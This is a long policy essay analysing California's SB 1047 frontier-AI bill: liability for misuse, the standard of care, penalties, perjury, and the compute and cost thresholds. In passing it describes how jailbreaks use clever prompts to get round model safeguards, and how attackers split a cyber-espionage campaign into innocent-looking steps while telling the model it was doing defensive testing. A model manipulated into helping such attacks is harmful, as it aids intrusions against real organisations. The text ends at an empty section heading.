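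Whether the bill applied the precautionary principle depends on the version of the principle. The enrolled text fits Rio's modest version, since it called for protective measures against a catastrophe that was still uncertain, but it does not fit the Wingspread version. It was incompatible with permissionless innovation as a default, because its duties applied whether or not anyone had made a case against a particular model. Thierer's exception could have justified the bill only if the danger was real and near enough, and the two sides disagreed about both the law and the evidence on that point.

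### Punishing misuse instead

The critics wanted the law to punish people who misused a model rather than regulate the model itself. In its letter, published by the R Street Institute, the August coalition said that lawmakers could deal with any misuse by holding bad actors directly responsible, and pointed out that the legislature was already advancing several bills that did so.

This rule makes sense because the person who plans an attack knows what he intends, while the developer of a general-purpose model sees at most a series of requests, many of which an honest user might also make. A law that holds the developer responsible will tend to block legitimate uses along with criminal ones. Midha compared the bill to blaming a car maker for an accident caused by a driver who had modified the car. He also argued that AI only increased the speed and scale of familiar attacks such as spear phishing,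 so the country should spend its money on defending against them.

Ball observed that the listed harms were already illegal and that governments spent heavily on policing them proactively, so his version of the argument did not rely on punishment after the event. Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and skill as well as information, and a state can watch for people trying to get them. If weapons projects usually fail because of physical obstacles, controls on materials and equipment may prevent more deaths than controls on software.

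The main reply is that the threat of punishment does little to prevent the worst crimes. A court cannot restore the lives lost in an engineered epidemic, and a person willing to start one may be ready to die in it. The attacker could also be a foreign government's agent beyond the reach of California's courts. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which argued that waiting until "concrete harms materialize" would almost certainly mean regulating too late. It reasoned that AI progresses faster than legislation, that nobody can reliably predict what a new system will be able to do, and that models spread quickly.

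Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares making people pay for the damage they cause with setting safety rules in advance. Liability works well when the people who create a risk understand it better than a regulator does, which supports the critics' case, because an AI company knows its model better than state regulators do. It works badly when the damage could exceed what the responsible party owns, or when that party might escape a lawsuit. The bill covered harms starting at mass casualties or $500 million in damage, which is more than almost any individual attacker could pay for.

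Shavell's argument does not support Midha's position. Shavell compared two ways of giving people who create risks a reason to be careful, rules they must follow beforehand and damages they must pay afterwards. Midha's zero-liability rule would have applied neither to developers and left the whole burden on the attacker. Critics who preferred ordinary negligence law to SB 1047 had a more defensible position, because a careless developer would at least have risked paying damages.

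Midha's misuse rule, which targeted malicious users, also did not deal with damage done by a model acting with little human oversight, because there may be no malicious user in such a case. The bill counted this kind of damage among its critical harms. Midha answered that models were highly unlikely to go rogue and that fears of it were largely science fiction. His rule therefore depended on a factual claim about what AI systems would do.

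### Were the harms "entirely theoretical"?

The August coalition made that claim more broadly. It called the harms the bill targeted "entirely theoretical" and wrote that there were no real-world examples of third parties using foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT-4) to cause mass casualties. The coalition was right about the past, and the bill's supporters did not really dispute that. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill concerned models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". They thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm.

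The staff's evidence was not strong. They relied heavily on open letters, including a 2023 statement in which AI researchers and company executives compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Such letters show that many well-informed people were worried, but not how much a model helps someone build a weapon, and there was little public research measuring that in mid-2024. The critics had reason to say that legislators were imposing definite costs to prevent a harm of unknown probability.

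The coalition went further, quoting what it called the latest independent academic research to argue that models like ChatGPT "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and so posed no existential threat to humanity. Its footnote cited an article on ScienceDaily, a site that carries universities' research announcements. The underlying paper was *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* by Sheng Lu, Irina Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024), from universities in Bath and Darmstadt.

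Lu and colleagues tested other researchers' claim about emergent abilities, which are skills that seem to appear suddenly once a model is large enough, although nobody trained the model for them. In more than a thousand experiments, they took away the help that models usually get, such as worked examples in the prompt, and the apparently emergent skills mostly vanished. They concluded that the skills came from a combination of following examples, memory and knowledge of language. The largest models they tested had about 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

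This is relevant to one of the fears behind SB 1047, that a model might develop dangerous abilities and pursue its own ends, but much less relevant to misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon will give the model instructions and examples, which Lu and colleagues removed from their tests. They did not measure whether models helped people with biology or hacking, and the models they used were far smaller than any that the bill would have covered. One of the researchers, Harish Tayyar Madabushi, said publicly that regulating AI because of perceived existential threats would be premature. The coalition therefore represented the researchers' opinion fairly, but the experiments could not support a conclusion about future models.

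The study is also in tension with the critics' best argument about timing. Ball thought that developers could not assess a model before training because new capabilities emerged unpredictably. If Lu and colleagues were right that such capabilities were not truly emergent, assessing a model before training would be easier than Ball feared. A critic who uses both arguments would need to explain how they fit together.

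Better evidence began to arrive after Newsom's veto, in which he had asked for regulation based on empirical analysis. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. The company said it had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but that it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. This test is very close to the one in the February bill, and Anthropic applied it to a finished model that it could examine.

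In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. It estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work and said a few of the intrusions had succeeded. The attackers had broken the task into innocent-looking steps and told the model it was doing defensive security testing. Ball had shown the same weakness with his phishing email, which was a much smaller task.

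These reports make the word "entirely" harder to defend, because they show that models could take part in the kinds of activity the bill addressed. However, they came from the company that made the models, which had commercial reasons to appear both capable and responsible, and outsiders could not check all the details. Neither described harm near the bill's thresholds of mass casualties or $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. One concerned helping a novice with some of the steps towards a weapon, and the other concerned espionage against 30 organisations.

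The thresholds also mean that neither side should expect the usual kind of proof. Regulators can judge how dangerous a machine is from a record of many small accidents, but a harm defined as mass casualties may leave no such record before it happens. A later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that waiting for stronger evidence could "leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible". Thierer's rule requires a compelling case first. For this class of harm, that case would have to rest on test results, near misses and incidents well below the threshold. The bill's testing and incident-reporting requirements would have produced some of that evidence.

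## Could developers have been sued or jailed for what users did?

Critics warned that SB 1047 would make developers responsible for their users' crimes, usually by comparing an AI model to a familiar tool. Midha compared it to a car that its driver had modified, and Howard compared it to a word processor. In April 2024, in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*, Ball asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have bothered to found Apple in the 1970s if they had had to guarantee, at the risk of jail, that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes.

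The Foundation for American Innovation objected that SB 1047 made developers "presumptively responsible" for preventing misuse of their models. It cited the case of MafiaBoy, a 15-year-old who in 2000 used a personal computer to knock Yahoo, eBay, Amazon and other popular websites offline, causing damage estimated at $7.5 million to $1.2 billion. The foundation thought it would have been ludicrous to prosecute Microsoft for the attacks.

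Ng developed the comparison furthest in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter to readers written after the Senate vote in May. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, he argued, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful, and people would lose blenders and dialysis machines. He wanted regulators to judge the blender instead of the motor. He added that nobody knew how to build a model that users could not adapt to harmful ends, since people regularly "jailbroke" even well-protected commercial models by using cleverly written prompts to get round the safeguards.

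SB 1047 would have judged developers on whether they had taken enough care to guard against a small class of catastrophes. No version made them liable whenever a user did harm, which is the rule implied by these comparisons. The comparisons are still correct that the maker of a general-purpose tool cannot foresee every use, and that good uses vastly outnumber bad ones.

Some businesses already have a similar legal duty. American drug distributors must watch for suspicious opioid orders, and in the early 2020s state attorneys general won settlements worth billions of dollars from distributors accused of ignoring them, although other people had diverted and misused the pills. But a distributor knows much more about its orders than a developer knows about a stranger's prompts, so this comparison unfairly favors the bill as much as Ng's favors its critics.

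### When a user's crime would have counted

The bill's duties of care, testing requirements and ban on risky releases all concerned the chance that a model would "cause or materially enable" a "critical harm". So a user's crime mattered only if it could cause harm on that scale and the model could make a real difference to it.

Suppose a criminal had used a covered model in a cyberattack on a water system that did $600 million of damage. Under SB 1047's enrolled text, the attack would normally have counted as a "critical harm" only if the model had carried it out or given precise instructions for it. A general explanation of how water systems work would not have been enough.

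A court would also have had to consider whether the criminal could have found the instructions elsewhere, because the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other sources. The July print in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024) had a broader exclusion, covering any information publicly accessible from sources other than a covered model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* with the example of a model that combined obscure virology papers into a method for making a bioweapon. Each paper might be public, but only an expert could put them together. The change increased developers' exposure, although most of the August amendments reduced it.

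The bill would have excluded harm that a criminal caused by using the model alongside ordinary hacking software, if the model had not materially contributed to what that software could do.

The August amendments also excluded harm that the developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who made a safe model dangerous but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. He wrote that the original developer would not be liable under ordinary tort law, which lets injured people sue those who harmed them, and that the bill was not meant to change this. Altering an open-weight model usually costs far less than building one, so the exclusion was less reassuring for developers who published their weights.

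The same amendments added "materially" to the main definition, which in July had covered any harm that a model "caused or enabled". Taken literally, the July wording might have covered harms where the model gave only trivial help, such as translating an email for the attacker.

An attack like MafiaBoy's would have been hard to fit into the enrolled bill's definition. The definition limited cyberattacks to those on critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economy, public health or safety. Losing eBay for a few days probably would not have qualified, and instructions for such a simple attack are easy to find. The April print already included the limit to critical infrastructure.

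A harm that met every part of the definition would not by itself have made the developer liable. The Attorney General could have sued only for a violation of the bill's own rules. In the water-system case, the state would have had to show, for example, that the developer had tested the model carelessly or ignored its safety protocol. A developer that had done everything a careful company would do might have owed nothing under the bill, despite $600 million of damage.

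The ban on release made this a little less certain. It applied if there was "an unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and it did not mention care. A court might therefore have found a model's risk unreasonable even if the company had tested it carefully before release. But the court would probably have judged the risk as negligence law generally does, by what a reasonable person should have recognised at the time. The drafters also softened the ban in August. The July print referred to an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause a critical harm, and the enrolled text changed "can" to "will".

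### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

The July version of the bill required a developer's protocol to "provide reasonable assurance" that the company would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In its letter of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained that the bill defined this phrase only as not meaning full or practical certainty. That left unclear how much assurance short of certainty would be enough. Two weeks later, Wiener replaced the standard with reasonable care.

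The new standard depended on how a developer behaved, rather than on how confident it could be in the result. Suppose a company runs every test its competitors run, adds several of its own and finds nothing dangerous, but its scientists admit that the tests might miss an ability that skilled users could draw out later. Under the old standard, a court might have decided that these tests could not provide assurance. Under the new one, the company would have had a good defence because it had taken the precautions a careful developer would take. Calvin said the standard was changed because models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm.

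Brookings thought the old standard had probably demanded more of developers than reasonable care, which had centuries of legal precedent behind it. It expected the switch to reasonable care to make safety practices less rigorous and the law more certain.

Judges and scholars sometimes express reasonable care as a formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A person is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

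B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the amount by which it reduces the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. If a $5 million testing programme would cut the chance of a $500 million disaster from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, it prevents an expected loss of $10 million, and a careful developer should pay for it. If it would cut the chance by only 0.02 percentage points, it prevents an expected loss of $100,000 and is not worth the money. In 2024, nobody could say with much confidence which of these was closer to the truth for a frontier model, so a court applying the formula would have lacked a reliable estimate of P, the number that matters most for this kind of risk.

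The enrolled text therefore gave courts more practical things to look at. Four considerations were "relevant but not conclusive" in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol was worse than, similar to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models;
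- how rigorously it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

A developer's liability would have depended largely on how its safety protocol compared with those of other developers. Companies would have had to publish their protocols, so a developer could have read its competitors' versions and copied the best parts. Each improvement by one company would also have raised the standard for the others. The company with the most powerful model might have had no comparable developer to be judged against.

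Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, welcomed the change. His letter, quoted in Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), listed "clarifying the standard of care" among the bill's benefits because he thought it would deter harm by users and others downstream.

Jess Miers, a visiting law professor at the University of Akron who had worked for Chamber of Progress, argued that "reasonable care" was vague enough to trap developers in endless litigation. A court could judge them against changing industry practice and against their own protocols. She made the argument in Techdirt's *SB 1047*, written while the bill was on Newsom's desk. She was partly working from an old version, since she also described the positive safety determination, which legislators had removed in June. The final text did include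 "reasonable care."

She was right that "reasonable care" had little clear meaning in this field. Lawyers can advise a surgeon or a lorry driver about it because both professions have settled customs and a long record of cases. Frontier AI had a handful of companies, practices that changed every few months and no decided cases about catastrophe.

The drafters could have given developers more certainty, as they did elsewhere in the bill. A developer that posted a notice of whistleblower rights in its workplaces, or sent one to its staff every year, was "presumed to be in compliance" with the duty to inform them. The enrolled text gave no such presumption to a developer that followed a good safety protocol. This would have kept companies from using a weak protocol they had written themselves as a defense, but it also left even the most careful developers without a guarantee that they had complied.

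Miers also worried that the bill would discourage red teaming, in which a company's own staff or contractors attack a model to find its weaknesses. She argued that if every weakness they found could be used against the company in court, some developers would try not to find any. The bill partly addressed this by requiring an assessment and counting rigorous investigation in a developer's favour, so ignorance would have been a poor defence. But a company could still have met the requirement with a respectable set of standard tests, while avoiding more imaginative ones that might have revealed something embarrassing.

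### What the state could have won

The rules on penalties and court orders changed almost as much as the standard of care. The 8 April print of the bill, reproduced in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), provided that the Attorney General "shall" sue on reasonable cause to believe that somebody was breaking the law, whereas the enrolled text used "may".

| | 8 April print | 3 July print | Enrolled text |
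|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of development cost, excluding labour; 30% for later violations | 10% of compute cost; 30% for later violations | 10% of compute cost; 30% for later violations |
| Did a penalty require harm or danger? | No | No | Yes: actual harm, or an imminent threat to public safety |
| Did an injunction require harm or danger? | Yes | Yes | No express condition |
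| Perjury | Applied to the certificate that a model qualified for exemption | Applied to the certification of compliance | No perjury clause |

For the developer in the water-system example, with $200 million of compute, the maximum penalty would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. It was unclear from the text whether two failures in the same incident counted as separate violations. If a court had counted careless testing and weak cybersecurity separately, the maximum for both would have been $80 million. Auditors and operators of computing clusters would have faced much smaller fines, starting at $50,000. The bill capped their fines for related violations at $10 million but set no such cap for developers.

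The penalties were large for most companies, but the maximum for a first violation was only about 3 per cent of the $600 million loss. Developers could have owed more in damages, which the Attorney General could seek separately, along with legal fees. The existing civil code also allowed punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant, if there was clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

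It is unclear how large the damages could have been, because the enrolled text listed "monetary damages" without saying whose losses the state could recover. Earlier versions provided for damages "to persons aggrieved", but the July print omitted those words. On a broad reading of the enrolled text, the Attorney General might have claimed the whole $600 million on behalf of the victims. On a narrow reading, the state could have claimed only its own losses, and everyone else would have had to sue under ordinary law.

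The enrolled text allowed penalties without a critical harm, since it set no minimum amount for the injury, damage or theft that could trigger them. A developer with poor cybersecurity might even have owed a penalty after thieves copied its own model weights, since the text covered "theft or misappropriation of property" and did not require the property to be someone else's. An Attorney General would probably have reserved such complicated litigation for more serious incidents.

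The bill would have voided any contract term, including in a developer's terms of service, that waived liability for violations or shifted it to customers in exchange for access. A court could also have held a group of companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and that structure would have frustrated recovery.

The July version of the bill let a court order a developer to shut down or delete a model that had caused harm or posed an imminent danger, and Andreessen Horowitz warned that start-ups relying on the model might suddenly lose access to it. The August amendments removed shutdown and deletion from the list of remedies, although a court could still grant any other relief it considered appropriate. Calvin pointed out that California courts could already issue injunctions, which are orders to do or stop doing something, but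 only against wrongful acts that threatened irreparable injury. The enrolled text left that rule in place.

### Was any of this liability new?

In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, dated 1 July, Wiener wrote that anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer, whatever the size of the company. He called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow" by comparison, because only the Attorney General could sue under it, and only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and "if a catastrophe then occurs".

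His claim about catastrophe was wrong when he made it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had summarised the remedies in the latest version of the bill, dated 20 June, in its hearing analysis. Courts could issue orders and award damages in response to harm or an imminent risk, so the state did not have to wait for a catastrophe. Civil penalties required neither, so a developer that skipped its safety assessment could have owed up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train its model.

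The August amendments brought the bill closer to Wiener's description by tying penalties to harm or imminent danger. They appear in the version dated 19 August on LegiScan, seven weeks after his letter. The amended bill would still have let the state act against an imminent threat, or against harm far smaller than a catastrophe.

Wiener's claim about who could sue was better supported, since private citizens could not bring a case under the bill. But the bill would have added to existing liability. Under the enrolled text, its duties were "cumulative" with those under other laws and did not limit existing rights or remedies. The Attorney General could have sued a company under SB 1047 while thousands of victims sued it under tort law over the same event.

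The bill might also have helped those victims. California law generally presumes that a defendant was negligent if it broke a statute designed to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred. The drafters initially had private lawsuits in mind. The April version would have required the Frontier Model Division to propose jury instructions for cases brought by "individuals injured by a hazardous capability", using factors similar to the four in the enrolled text. By July, the instructions were instead for cases about violations of the bill.

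Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability was narrower than Wiener claimed. Most software comes with a contract between developer and user, and California courts do not usually let one party to a contract sue the other for negligence over a purely financial loss. The firm cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank*, in which the state's supreme court in 2022 rejected a homeowner's negligence claim over his bank's handling of his requests to modify a loan. SB 1047 would have added audits, protocols, penalties and court orders that tort law does not impose on software companies in advance.

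The firm was right about the added duties, but its contract argument does not apply to most of the harms in the bill. The rule concerns financial loss and does not generally protect a company whose negligence kills people or destroys their property. People poisoned in an attack on a water system would also probably never have signed the developer's terms of service.

A better version of the argument, which the firm's letter did not make, concerns purely economic losses. In 2019, the California Supreme Court ruled that local businesses could not recover such losses in negligence after a huge gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, even though they had no contract with the gas company. Much of the damage from a cyberattack might be lost sales and interrupted work. If the bill allowed the Attorney General to claim those losses, it could have made developers pay for damage that ordinary negligence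 law leaves victims to bear.

Miers objected on different grounds, arguing that holding the original developer responsible for what others did contradicted long-standing principles about online platforms. The main one, Section 230, protects a company from liability for information that someone else provides, but a language model writes its own answers. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that such output might fall outside the law's protection, but no court had settled the point when the legislature was considering SB 1047.

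Ordinary tort law can also hold a company liable for harm that someone else directly caused. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a cash prize to the first listener to find its travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers raced after him along a freeway, and one forced another car onto the central divider, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because reckless driving by listeners was a foreseeable result of the contest. Liability is harder to establish when a criminal attacks deliberately, but misuse by someone else does not automatically excuse a company if it was foreseeable.

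Scholars who studied AI and tort law in 2024 generally thought existing liability was significant, but did not agree that it was enough. In the RAND report *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey found that developers already faced considerable liability if their models caused harm, particularly if they fell short of the industry's leading safety practices. They also found that it was very uncertain how courts would apply the law. The first finding supports Wiener's claim that SB 1047 did not create developers' liability, and the second explains why Amodei saw value in clarifying the standard.

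Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thought existing law would be too weak a deterrent. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) starts from the problem that a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and that nobody may be left to sue after the worst disasters. He proposed strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain harms however careful it has been, and punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. SB 1047's penalties for imminent danger had a similar purpose, but the bill was more cautious than his proposal because it required a violation and capped the amount.

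Negligence law may already have required frontier developers to test their models and guard against catastrophic misuse. If so, the investors were objecting to a duty their companies already had, apart from the paperwork and penalties. If it required much less, Wiener was wrong to tell founders that the bill created no significant new risk of liability. No court had decided a case that could show which was true.

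### Could anyone have gone to prison?

The fear of prison arose because the bill asked technology executives to sign forms under penalty of perjury. Perjury is the crime of knowingly making a false statement under oath or in a signed declaration with the same legal force, and in California it carries a sentence of two to four years. Some critics played up the threat. Brookings quotes a claim that the bill would let the state jail developers for the "thoughtcrime" of doing AI research.

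Ball wrote in April that developers would have to guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that their models had no hazardous capability. The bill did include a perjury clause, but it did not require a guarantee. The 8 April version still used the "reasonably exclude" test and allowed for good-faith errors, so developers would have been signing a statement about their reasons for thinking a model safe.

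Y Combinator's June letter went further, saying that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this categorically false and irresponsible. He wrote that perjury requires a lie, so an honest mistake, a wrong prediction about a model or a disaster caused by a model would not count. Brookings reached the same conclusion from California's jury instructions, which require that a defendant willfully stated something was true while knowing it was false. By that standard, Y Combinator's claim was wrong, since a developer that did not anticipate a misuse could hardly have lied about it.

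Andreessen Horowitz argued more carefully. It had said publicly that the bill would create criminal liability "in some cases", which was true as long as the perjury clause remained. Its lawyers conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" but argued that the legal standard was willfulness, meaning that a person is willing to commit the act and knows the relevant facts. That standard is closer to Wiener's account than the firm suggested, because an officer who believes a false statement does not know it is false.

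The lawyers' stronger argument concerned what officers had to swear to. By July, the certification covered the nature and magnitude of the critical harms a model might reasonably cause, and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them. Judgements about uncertain events are much harder to label true or false than a date or a bank balance. The firm feared that an officer who left out a remote but terrible possibility could face prosecution. It predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every risk they could think of, making the forms less informative. It also cited research suggesting that too much financial disclosure can lead analysts to make worse decisions.

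California's penal code supports the firm's argument a little more than its letter did. The code treats an unqualified statement that the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to one the speaker knows to be false. An officer who swore, without checking, that the company had complied with every requirement would have taken a risk, even without knowing of any violation. Wiener's phrase "an intentional lie" slightly understated that risk. An officer who described the company's tests and admitted their limits would have had little to fear, and the certification called for this kind of detail, including the materials the officer had reviewed.

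According to Brookings, prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and rarely win them, because it is hard to prove what somebody knew. Brookings also noted the opposite worry, that an ambitious prosecutor might use the clause as a weapon. A small chance of prison can influence an executive more than a large chance of a fine that the company would pay, so the clause could have discouraged people even without any convictions.

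Wiener removed the perjury penalty on 15 August. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported the next day that he had done so and had changed the legal standard for developers, which some people thought weakened the bill. The new wording appeared in the 19 August print. The enrolled text still required a senior officer to sign the statement of compliance, which contained much the same information, but no longer under penalty of perjury.

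Calvin wrote that the bill now imposed "no new criminal liability", and that existing law on submitting false documents to public agencies would apply to the compliance statements. California already makes it a felony for anyone to knowingly file a false instrument in a public office, and a prosecutor might have argued that a dishonest statement qualified. An executive who lied to the Attorney General about a dangerous model could therefore still have risked prison.

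## Which models would the compute and cost thresholds have covered?

These duties and penalties would have applied only to developers of models large enough to count as covered models. Wiener wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that the bill reached "only large labs, not startups". Andreessen Horowitz answered a month later that even early-stage start-ups routinely spent more than the threshold on training. They disagreed partly because the bill's definition of a covered model changed in substance at least four times between February and August.

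### How the definition changed

As introduced, SB 1047 had a compute threshold but no cost threshold. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers use to compare leading models. It also covered models that fell short on a particular benchmark but had similar general capability.

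By 16 April, the California Legislature's print covered two kinds of model: those above 10^26 operations, and those trained with enough compute to match what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024. Fixing the comparison at 2024 mattered a great deal, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, the amount of compute that brought a model under the bill would have fallen like this, with t counted in months from 2024:

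effective threshold = 10^26 × 2^(−t/8)

After two years it would have been an eighth of 10^26, and after three years about one twenty-third.

The 5 June version of the bill dropped the comparison and required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. Wiener had promised the change. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to Transformer's *Wiener*.

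Without a separate rule for fine-tuned models, the original developer would have stayed responsible for a model however much someone else retrained it. The June version of the bill set the threshold for fine-tuning at 25 per cent of the original model's training compute. Only the original developer was sure to know that figure, and thezvi noted in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the bill now required developers to give people who fine-tuned their models enough information to work out whether they had reached the threshold. Two weeks later the Assembly replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, and in August it added a cost test.

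| Print | Newly trained model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | More than 10^26 operations in 2024, or similar performance or general capability | No separate threshold |
| 16 April | More than 10^26 operations, or enough compute to match a 10^26 model of 2024 | No separate threshold |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Left the original developer's responsibility above 25% of the original compute |
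| 20 June | Same, but a state agency could reset the compute figure from 2027 | At least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| 19 August and enrolled text | Same | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |

### What a run at the threshold would have cost

In 2024 most companies trained large models on Nvidia's H100 chip, which can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second. A real training run gets perhaps 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10^14. At that rate, 10^26 operations take

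10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

A cluster of 30,000 chips would need a little over three months to complete the training run. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $139 million, so the bill would have covered the model. At $1.40, it would cost about $97 million, and the developer would have had no duties under the bill. The run reaches the bill's $100 million threshold at $1.44 per chip-hour.

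| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Smallest run the bill would have covered |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $208 million | 10^26 |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 |
| $1.40 | $97 million | 1.03 × 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88 × 10^26 |

As computing became cheaper, a model of a given size would have fallen outside the bill once it cost less than $100 million to train. Faster chips would have had the same effect as lower prices, because both increase the number of operations a dollar buys. The $100 million floor would also have risen with inflation from 2026, exempting slightly larger models.

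According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* of the August text, the state agency could have changed only the compute thresholds, so the $100 million cost floor left it little room to widen the definition for newly trained models. At a compute price of $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so lowering the compute threshold below that would have covered no additional models. At any price under $1.44, lowering it at all would have made no difference.

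The agency would have had more influence over fine-tuning. At $2 an hour, the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $42 million to reach, well above the $10 million floor, which would buy about 7.2 × 10^24 operations. If the agency had lowered the threshold to that level, companies that spent between $10 million and $42 million retraining a covered model could have become developers under the bill.

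Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection understood that a fixed dollar floor could become too lenient. They wrote that the legislature might have to change the floor itself if the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations fell below $100 million and such models proved broadly capable of causing critical harms.

### Would start-ups soon have come under the bill?

In an interview published on 19 June, Midha told founders that better algorithms and cheaper computing would soon let much smaller models match a 10^26 model, so the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models". That was a fair reading of the April version of the bill but wrong about the 5 June version, which had removed the comparison with 2024 performance. Midha knew about the $100 million floor and said it shared "the same fundamental flaws" as the compute threshold. But the two respond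 to progress in opposite ways, because better chips make it cheaper to reach 10^26 operations and harder to spend $100 million doing it.

Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers repeated the mistake in August. They cited Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and said it was "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover many start-ups. They compared the bill to American export controls of the 1990s, which restricted the sale of "supercomputers" slower than a modern phone. The comparison fits a rule based only on computing power, as the bill's was until June.

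The comparison with export controls also confuses speed with total work. The export controls measured how fast a machine could calculate, while SB 1047 counted all the operations used to train a model. Midha's interviewer made this mistake when he described the threshold as 10^26 operations per second and said that a 1990s Macintosh would have been a national security threat by "this bill's parameters". The firm's letter gives the speed of an iPhone 14 as 15.8 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the phone would need about 200,000 years to perform 10^26 operations.

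The lawyers had a better argument about the growth of spending. They cited an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that the compute used to train models was growing 4.1-fold each year. Epoch has separately estimated that the cost of training the leading models rose about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a company that spent $20 million on its best model in 2024 would have reached $100 million in a little under two years. Some start-ups would surely have tried to keep pace. But a company that could spend $100 million on computing for one model could presumably also afford a safety team.

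Andreessen Horowitz argued that start-ups already spent this much because many of them, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million. Money raised is a poor guide to the cost of one model, because it also pays for salaries, data, failed experiments, several generations of models and the computers that serve customers. Mistral, a French start-up, had raised close to €500 million, including a round led by Andreessen Horowitz, when it released its flagship model in February 2024. Its chief executive told the Wall Street Journal that the model had cost less than €20 million to train. On those figures, Mistral could have trained its flagship many times over without producing a model covered by the bill.

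Wiener's assurance that start-ups "aren't covered" was also too strong, because the bill did not exempt young companies. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was barely a year old when it raised $6 billion in May 2024 from investors including Andreessen Horowitz. Grok 3, which it released nine months later, almost certainly passed both thresholds. Wiener's statement holds for small companies, which is probably what most founders took "start-ups" to mean.

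He was also slightly wrong about fine-tuning. In his July letter, he wrote that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million to train, though he also mentioned that using "massive amounts of compute" for fine-tuning could bring a developer under it. The lawyers pointed out that the fine-tuning test had no cost threshold, and Orrick's summary of the July version lists none. Under that version, a company could have become the developer of a covered model by spending about $42 million to fine-tune someone else's model.

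The August amendment added the $10 million floor. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presented it as protection for open-source developers and pointed out that no agency could change it. At 2024 prices, everyone it exempted was already exempt under the 3 × 10^25 compute threshold. The floor would have mattered only if the agency lowered that threshold or computing became about four times cheaper.

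The same amendments dealt with a problem particular to open models. Someone who downloads one may not know how much fine-tuning it has already had. Under the new wording, a company acquired duties only if it did the whole threshold amount of fine-tuning itself.

### Had existing models already passed the fine-tuning test?

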